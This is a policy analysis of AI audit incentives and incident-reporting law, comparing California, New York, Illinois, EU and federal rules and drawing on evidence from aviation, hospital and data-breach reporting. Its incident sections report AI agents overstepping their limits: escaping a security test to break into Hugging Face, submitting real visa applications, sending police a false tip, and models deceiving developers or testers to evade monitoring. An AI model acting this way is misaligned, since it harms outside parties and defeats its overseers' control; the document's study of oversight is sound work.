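Suppose the government pays a bounty of 2 units for each unsafe company caught. While every company is unsafe, a good auditor expects to earn 1.2 from the bounty, or 0.2 after her costs of 1. Once the companies learn to behave safely around her, she catches nobody and loses 1. She then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because she can't collect it when there are no unsafe companies to catch.

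Bova recommends paying every auditor by default and taking the money back if the government later discovers unsafe conduct the auditor missed. In the model, with a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave safely earns 0.2, while a bad auditor loses the payment and earns nothing. This assumes the government discovers what the auditor missed, which in practice requires reliable information about incidents. The scheme can also slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. The model shows how incentives might work, but no government has tested either scheme on AI auditors.

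Auditors in Gujarat earned the accuracy bonus when their results matched the recheck, whether the plant was clean or dirty. So, unlike with a bounty for violations, they didn't lose income when plants improved.

### Government inspectors and inspected auditors

A government can avoid the auditor's conflict of interest by sending its own inspectors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied random inspections by California's workplace safety agency in dangerous industries. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on employment, sales or business survival.

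This is good evidence for inspections, but only indirect evidence for audits. The inspectors could order repairs and impose fines, and the businesses neither chose nor paid them. The comparison workplaces also knew an inspector might come, so the study measures the effect of a visit, not the deterrent effect of the whole system. The study gives more support to evaluators assigned by the state, as in California's ASSURE Act, than to auditors hired by developers.

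Companies in the United States still choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work. The law created the board for the whole country at once, so researchers have had to look for natural comparison groups. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States by whether the board could inspect their auditors, since some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. Companies whose auditors could be inspected received more warnings that they might fail and more reports of weak financial controls, and they showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems.

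Investors also seem to value the inspections. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after the board began to inspect a company's auditor. Investors therefore trusted the figures more, though the figures may not have been more accurate.

Stricter oversight can also reduce the number of auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008, and that those firms had done poorer work than the ones that stayed. Accounting had enough other firms to manage without them, but if AI lost even a few of its evaluators, developers might have nobody qualified to hire.

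Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Rechecks are much less useful when auditors know in advance what work will be checked, so the visits in Gujarat were unannounced.

### What AI lacks

The Gujarat audits produced numbers that could be rechecked. The engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same place and in the same way, and compared the results with a legal limit. An auditor's conclusion that a frontier developer has adequate controls is harder to recheck because it is a judgement, and a second auditor might honestly disagree. Individual tests are easier to recheck, but only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model that the auditor examined.

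Random assignment needs enough auditors and clients. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year and assign them to hundreds of plants. With only a few frontier developers, random assignment may mean choosing between two or three qualified firms. Each client also matters more to an auditor. Suppose a developer's future business is worth $2 million in profit to an auditor, and the developer would leave with 80% probability after a bad report. Reporting problems honestly would then cost the auditor $1.6 million on average. If only one in 20 false reports is punished, the penalty must exceed $32 million to deter the auditor from lying, and a small audit firm may be unable to pay that much.

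AI has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board to check its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one. They also recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for and publish independent studies of audit quality. If companies fund these studies, the researchers could face the same conflict of interest as the auditors they judge.

Audits are more likely to change behaviour when a regulator acts on the results. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. Honest reports alone might have changed little, just as an employer in New York can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the same hiring tool.

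Researchers measured pollution after the experiment in Gujarat and counted injuries after the inspections in California. Nobody can count the catastrophes an audit prevented, so a study of frontier AI audits would need a substitute measure, such as how many safeguards an independent team can bypass a year after the audit.

The hiring tool comes much closer to meeting these conditions. There are many employers, the main calculation is simple, and a second auditor can repeat it from the same records. New York City could assign auditors at random to half of the employers that say Local Law 144 covers them, pay the auditors from a common fund and recheck a fifth of their work. If the city compared selection rates in the two groups a year later, it would learn more about whether AI audits work than it has from the law's first three years. But employers could avoid the trial by saying the law doesn't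 cover them, so the city would first have to settle who is covered.

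## What counts as an incident, and who must report it

A company can avoid reporting an incident by deciding that the law doesn't cover it, which is also how employers avoid New York City's audits. In 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems, filed visa applications and sent the police a false tip. The only state law on frontier AI incidents then in force, California's, probably didn't require anyone to report these events.

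### Hazards, near misses and incidents

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and uses a broad definition that counts near misses as incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the two apart. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) quote its definitions in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

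- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, added the term *control incident*. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an event in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls their operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *control near-miss*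 stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Suppose evaluators tell the frontier model to attack a practice network and forget to cut off its internet access. The open connection is a hazard. If the model starts looking up a real company's servers and a monitor stops it, that is a near miss. If the model breaks in, that is a control incident. The company has also suffered a *cybersecurity incident*, which US law defines broadly as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

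A cybersecurity incident can happen without a control incident, and vice versa. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them and steals files, the agencies treat the theft as an instructed action, so it is a cybersecurity incident but not mainly a control incident. If the model makes an unauthorised payment through an account it was allowed to use, that is a control incident even though the model didn't hack anything.

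These terms do not form a single scale of severity. A control incident need not harm anyone, so under the OECD's definitions it may be only a hazard. If the hiring tool breaks discrimination law while scoring applicants exactly as its operator intended, that is an OECD incident but not a control incident. The three agencies want companies to score the severity of their own control incidents, and list severity scores as an area for future work.

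### What databases built from news can record

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that nobody is required to report to. The AI Incident Database relies on the public to submit accounts of harm, mostly news articles, and by 2024 it held more than 2,000 accounts. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents and hazards in news coverage. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* described the existing databases as dependent on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

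These databases have no legal threshold for inclusion. A single database can include a wrongful arrest, a faked recording of a politician and the deletion of a customer's files by an AI agent, whatever the size of the model involved. In this respect they serve both camps better than any of the reporting laws. But they record only what journalists or the public notice, so a rise in entries may mean either that AI is causing more harm or that more reporters are covering it.

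Voluntary databases also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a faulty tool, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. To distinguish these causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They may also need the model's written reasoning, which voluntary databases usually lack because it can be sensitive. A news story may show that a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to a stranger, but it usually can't show whether the agent misread its instructions or a malicious web page deceived it.

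### Triggers and deadlines

In a mandatory scheme, legislators have to decide who reports, what triggers the duty to report, when the reporting deadline starts to run, who sees the report and who investigates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* has a longer list that also includes the policy goal and whether people can report anonymously.

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

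1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident a model must help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
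3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the fourth trigger can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

New York and Illinois use the same four triggers. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 defined incidents more broadly, including a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that definition with California's wording.

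The table compares these laws with the EU's rules, the voluntary federal practices and California's proposed ASSURE Act.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four triggers above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT office |
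| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The same four | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | National authorities, in most cases |
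| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the riskiest general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | EU AI Office |
| Federal key practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | None in law, as the practices are voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |
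| ASSURE Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | A wider definition of critical safety incident | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are at imminent risk | State government; an authority in the one-hour cases |

The three state laws also give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident could kill or badly injure someone at any moment. But this emergency rule applies only once an event counts as a critical safety incident, and three of the four triggers for that require actual harm. If an agent escapes its developer's control and is about to hurt someone for the first time, the rule may not apply until someone is hurt, unless the agent also deceived its developer.

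### Who has to report, and from when

The state laws place the duty to report on developers. An employer, hospital or bank that uses a frontier model may report an incident as a member of the public, but officials need not review those reports, whereas they must review developers' reports. Every frontier developer has to report, although in California and New York only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for not doing so. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states, and in New York it rises to $3 million for later violations.

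Developers also do not have to report incidents involving models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, the threshold in all three states. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not exceed it. If a model below the threshold hacked a hospital and killed a patient, its developer would not have to report the incident, though California and Illinois encourage developers to do so.

The reporting deadline runs from when somebody learns of the incident. California counts from "discovering" it, so a developer could argue that it had discovered something odd but not yet a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because they also start the clock once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report immediately once it establishes a causal link between its system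 and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with 15 days as the outer limit. The provider may first send an incomplete report, which makes the short deadlines more practical. Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise regular updates until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered companies a form in advance, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same date. The high-risk rules were later postponed. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that define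 a high-risk system. Providers of systems such as hiring software therefore probably have little to report until 2 December 2027, the new date given in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

The postponement does not affect general-purpose models, whose developers already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports about those systems.

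### Who sees the report, and who investigates

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The only regular account the states require is an annual summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information for the governor and the legislature. These summaries are due from January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Because there are few frontier developers and the thresholds are high, a summary may cover only one or two incidents, or none. Officials would then find it hard to say anything useful without revealing which company was involved.

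Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could still use. But secrecy also prevents other developers from learning about that weakness unless officials warn them another way.

The state laws do not require anyone to investigate incidents. A developer's report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. New York's DIGIT office can fix some of this without new legislation, because the act lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

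EU law goes further by requiring the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes before it tells the authorities. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. But the provider is still investigating its own product and has an interest in finding that the customer misused it.

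The federal practices are the most demanding about evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that they call on companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the root causes before resuming operation. Companies should also open channels for affected outsiders to report problems. A company that followed these practices would produce much better information than the state laws require, but the practices are voluntary.

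Voluntary federal guidance could become binding on developers that choose to follow it. Officials in all three states may let a developer comply with state law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that they find at least as strict as their own rules. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the state law. The White House has also become more insistent. Hoefer reports that in October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process.

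### Four cases

Three of these cases happened in 2026, and the benefits case is invented. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they had been in force.

| Case | OECD definitions | Federal definitions | State laws | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Probably an incident | Control incident and cybersecurity incident | Below the threshold, according to California officials | Probably reportable under the Code of Practice |
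| Anthropic model files visa applications | Hazard | Control incident | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Hazard, unless it harmed someone | Control incident | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Benefits software underpays many people | Incident, if the errors broke the law | Neither | Not reportable | Reportable from December 2027, if the errors breach fundamental-rights law |

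In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth trigger could apply. Whether it does depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting its weak precautions, and whether they showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

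The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the ASSURE Act's sponsor, is less certain than the officials and says it is "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. That is also a serious criticism, because a developer has to decide within days whether the law applies.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the event but was not required to notify authorities in the state where it has its headquarters. The EU notification fits the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require injury.

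Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

This is close to a pure control incident. The model had no instruction to use the live site, and it did little harm. Hoefer does not consider it a conventional cyber intrusion, though the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident is broad enough that a lawyer could argue it applies, for example if the applications broke the website's terms of use. None of the four state triggers comes close to covering it. People worried about loss of control would still want to know about it, because an agent that replaces a broken practice form with a real one might also replace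 a practice power station with a real one.

In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

The state laws would have covered the tip only if it had led to an injury, for instance because armed officers went to the wrong house. The developer's conduct would have been the same either way, so whether public authorities heard about the failure would have depended on luck.

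A shorter deadline would have helped little. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and the state and EU deadlines start running only when somebody knows of an incident. If the state laws had covered the event, Anthropic might have met California's 15-day limit. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and check the logs promptly, as the federal practices recommend.

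Suppose a state agency uses software to calculate welfare payments, and an error costs 40,000 people $60 a month each, or $28.8 million a year in total. California's law does not apply because the software isn't a frontier model. Even if it were, the losses would take almost 35 years to reach the law's $1 billion threshold, and they would not come from a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. The federal definitions exclude the error because the software is doing what its operator set it up to do.

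EU law is the only one of these that might require a report. The AI Act classes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and it counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. A regulator and a provider could still disagree about whether an arithmetic error that affects everyone equally is such a breach. The two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" would probably not apply, because it depends on harm across several member states. An agency in one country could underpay a million people without triggering it.

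The software might also fall outside the AI Act because it is too simple. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which a fixed formula probably doesn't do. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government used a formula that averaged welfare recipients' annual income over fortnights. From 2016 to 2019 it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of recipients on that basis, and it later conceded that the debts were unlawful.

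So none of the American rules discussed here covers the ethics camp's typical concern. State legislators wrote their definitions with the existential-risk camp's fears in mind, but set the threshold so high that the definitions exclude the early signs of loss of control that this camp most wants to see.

### Proposals to widen reporting by frontier developers

California's legislators want to review the law less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues also concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Bauer-Kahan's office says the ASSURE Act would extend reporting to the summer's loss-of-control incidents, but its summary does not give the new definition.

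A more detailed plan comes from an AI governance think tank, in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. He makes seven recommendations:

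1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions reliably.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

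The first two would make the most difference to the three real cases, which all began in tests and caused nothing worse than embarrassment or a security breach. Existing state laws cover incidents associated with internal use, but a model early in its training may not yet have used enough computation to count as a frontier model. A clear rule on training and evaluation would remove doubt about whether such incidents are covered.

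The third and fifth depend on each other. An independent investigator who arrives a month after an incident can do little if the developer has deleted the logs or replaced the model. Attribution matters because the victim may notice an attack before the AI agent's developer knows that anything is wrong. If Hugging Face finds an intruder in its network, it needs to know that the intruder is an AI agent and whom to call.

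Safe harbours are the most contentious item because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The seventh recommendation addresses a gap in both American and European law. Notifying the EU did not oblige OpenAI to share what it had learned with other developers, who may have made the same mistake in their own tests.

All seven would leave the benefits software where it is, because they apply to frontier developers.

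### Reporting beyond frontier models

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, wants reporting rules to stop using model size as the test. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) say that thresholds based on computation can't account for AI agents, and that a system's autonomy, the setting in which people use it, and the tools it can operate would be better criteria. They want reporting across the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't see what users do with it. They warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. They also call for standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Finally, they argue that New York's law gives some companies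 reasons to avoid reporting, so the state should make reporting cheaper and manage conflicts of interest.

Their best evidence is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals had released such a worm, no frontier developer would have had anything to report. This example should interest the existential-risk camp as much as the ethics camp, since a small model that is misused can do more damage than a large one that is kept secure.

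A wider duty would not necessarily produce the missing report. The worm's author would not file one, and a victim might see an ordinary cyberattack with no sign of AI. The proposal is more convincing for organizations that openly use AI systems, such as the employer with the hiring tool or the agency with the benefits software, because they hold the records of who lost out. Of the three criteria, only the setting would cover the benefits software, because it has little autonomy and may use no tools.

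Autonomy and setting are also harder to define than computation. A developer can count operations before it releases a model, but lawyers could disagree about how autonomous an agent is. California's legislators told state officials that, when recommending changes to the definition of a frontier model, they should consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. I think this is a reason to combine the approaches rather than keep computation alone. Legislators could avoid arguments about autonomy by naming specific uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit, as the EU did.

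### Burden and overreporting

The more serious objection to all these proposals is that officials could receive more reports than they can handle, and could easily miss a real warning among minor complaints such as wrong restaurant bookings. Matias and Zhang mention Meta's Muse, an agent system that quickly gained more than four million users. If one user in 10,000 had a reportable problem each month, the state would receive about 4,800 reports a year from this product alone. At two hours each, they would occupy five or six full-time staff.

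Including near misses raises the number of reports further, because "reasonably foreseeable" is a vague standard and cautious lawyers will tell their clients to report whenever in doubt. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for serious break-ins, and even one near miss per million would have meant about 481 reports. Reporting would also be harder for small companies. A large developer can employ people to file reports in three states and the EU, each with its own form and deadline, but a small company that builds a product on someone else's model may have nobody to do it.

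Very short deadlines can make reports worse. Engineers who have one hour to describe an emergency may have to choose between writing to the government and stopping the agent. This is manageable if the first notice can be a phone call or a few lines, with details to follow. But a law that punished mistakes in the first notice would encourage companies to say as little as possible.

Legislators can reduce overreporting by keeping the list of incidents that must be reported narrow and specific, and leaving a voluntary channel for everything else. For frontier models, they could require a report whenever an agent acts without instruction on a system owned by someone outside the company. That rule would cover the Hugging Face, visa application and false tip incidents, but exclude the many attempts that a developer's own controls stop.

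A trigger based on the number of people affected would suit the benefits software better, because each error is small. American rules on health data already work this way. A hospital that discovers a breach affecting 500 or more people must notify the government within 60 days, and it can report smaller breaches once a year. An AI law could require a prompt report when the same error has wrongly denied money, work or credit to more than 500 people, and an annual count of smaller cases. The agency in the example underpaid 80 times that many people, so it would have to report promptly even if none of them thought $60 was worth a complaint.

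## Evidence on whether incident reporting reduces harm

Even a well-drafted duty to report reduces harm only if something changes afterwards. Somebody has to notice an event, report it, work out why it happened, turn the explanation into a lesson for others, and act on it. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about 33% of events (0.8^5) would lead to any improvement.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), pilots from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines, so the warning never reached the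 TWA crew.

### Aviation: a limited promise to people who report

The crash helped persuade the government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA had first tried to run a similar programme itself, but most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted the FAA, which could punish the people who reported (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1980). NASA had no such power, and it bars its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

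NASA's staff remove everything that could identify the people in a report. The FAA promises not to use the report against them, but it can still act if it learns of a violation in some other way. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may then record the violation but will waive the fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
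- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the reporter to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The reporter sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

If someone reports an accident or a crime, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the names left in.

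By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts clearly led to repairs. Eisenbraun describes one that prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. But NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". Flying became far safer over those 50 years, but engines, training and navigation also improved. The system is therefore good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions and that analysts can turn the reports into warnings, but weaker evidence of how much reporting reduces accidents.

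Originally, one report gave immunity to everyone involved in the event. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this immunity. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also complained that one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The resulting compromise protects only the person who files.

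Critics had feared that pilots would stop reporting. NASA was then receiving just over 5,000 reports a year, and it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. This growth shows that a reporting system can attract many reports without granting immunity to everybody involved. The narrower promise of immunity may still have discouraged some reports, since more flights and online filing could also have raised the total.

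Near-miss reports can also draw attention away from the places where most accidents happen. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) quotes the agency's official chronology on an earlier scheme, which gave immunity to airmen who reported near collisions in flight. Most of the hazardous near misses they reported in 1968 happened in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control, but most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. An agency that relied only on the reports would have neglected the places where most collisions happened. AI developers could make the same mistake, because they will notice near misses mainly in the tests and products they monitor closely.

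### Hospitals: comparing reports with patients' records

A regulator that only counts reports can't tell how many events went unreported. To solve this problem, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had reviewers independently examine the care of a sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and identify events that had harmed them. Investigators then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded.

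In the first comparison, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that the systems captured 14% of harm events among patients discharged in October 2008. Staff did not consider another 61% reportable, and they did not report the remaining 25% even though they commonly reported events of that kind.

A second comparison, on patients discharged in October 2018, traced events through more of the chain. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers:

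| Step | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Hospitals answered questions about the event | 266 |
| The hospital's systems had captured it | 94 |
| Investigators had enough information to follow it further | 48 |
| The hospital had investigated it | 17 |
| The hospital had changed something as a result | 11 |

Hospitals captured 35% of the events, missed 49%, and gave unclear answers about the rest. If the 48 events are typical of those captured, 23% of captured events led to a change, or about 8% of all harm events (35% × 23%). Counting every unclear case as captured would raise the 8% to about 12%. The captured share may have risen from 14% to 35% partly because the later study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports.

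Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions. For example, staff often left out known complications of a treatment because they expected these to happen occasionally.

A legal duty to report did not fix this. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but they reported five. The sample is small, but the hospitals already had these events on record. An AI company might similarly log an agent's strange behaviour without checking whether the law requires a report.

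### Data breaches: small effects and conflicting studies

Between 2003 and 2018 every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and found no greater effect from stricter laws. One reason for the modest effect is that many people do nothing after a warning. When the data broker ChoicePoint offered free credit monitoring to 163,000 people after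 a breach, fewer than 10% accepted.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) found that the effect of these laws depends on who receives the notice. The study compared each state that changed its law with a weighted average of other states whose identity theft had followed a similar path until then. A basic duty to notify the people affected reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%, and a duty to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. But when states required notices even for breaches that the company judged low-risk, reports rose by about 5%. People may have started to ignore warnings once they received too many. Or the notices may have led people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case harm did not rise.

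*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no later decrease in misuse of the stolen data. The finding on misuse is stronger evidence than the number of breaches, which is a poor measure because these laws reveal breaches that companies would have kept quiet. A fourth study, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), calls the effectiveness of the laws "far from settled". These studies suggest that telling individuals about breaches reduces harm slightly at best. Kesari's result on notifying regulators is more encouraging for AI, where victims often can't do much with a notice, but it comes from only one study.

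### Why a rising count can be good news

In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation noticed that its members' staff were filing fewer safety reports. Regulatory violations also fell, from six in January to none in June. AIN (2025) reported that the foundation considered seasonal effects, better training and safer flying, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part in reporting. NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month, which made lower participation a more plausible explanation.

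The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A rise in reported incidents can mean more use, more harm or more open reporting. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and 20 million the next, while the developer makes them safer and gets better at finding and reporting incidents. Reports could rise even though each task is less likely to cause harm.

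| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| True incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Share reported | 25% | 50% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |
| Reports per million tasks | 5 | 5 |

In this example, reports double from 50 to 100 even though the true rate halves from 20 to 10 incidents per million tasks, because the number of tasks doubles and the share of incidents reported rises from 25% to 50%. A regulator who divided reports by tasks would wrongly conclude that nothing had improved. She also needs to know the share of incidents reported each year. With the same 100 reports, the true rate would have stayed at 20 if that share had remained at 25%, and would have doubled to 40 if it had fallen to 12.5%.

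To estimate the share, she could search a random sample of records for incidents, as the hospital investigators did, and check how many the developer had reported. When incidents are rare, the sample has to be large. She needs roughly 96 incidents to estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points either way, so at 10 incidents per million tasks she would have to search almost 10 million tasks. Software could do much of the searching, but it would miss some incidents too.

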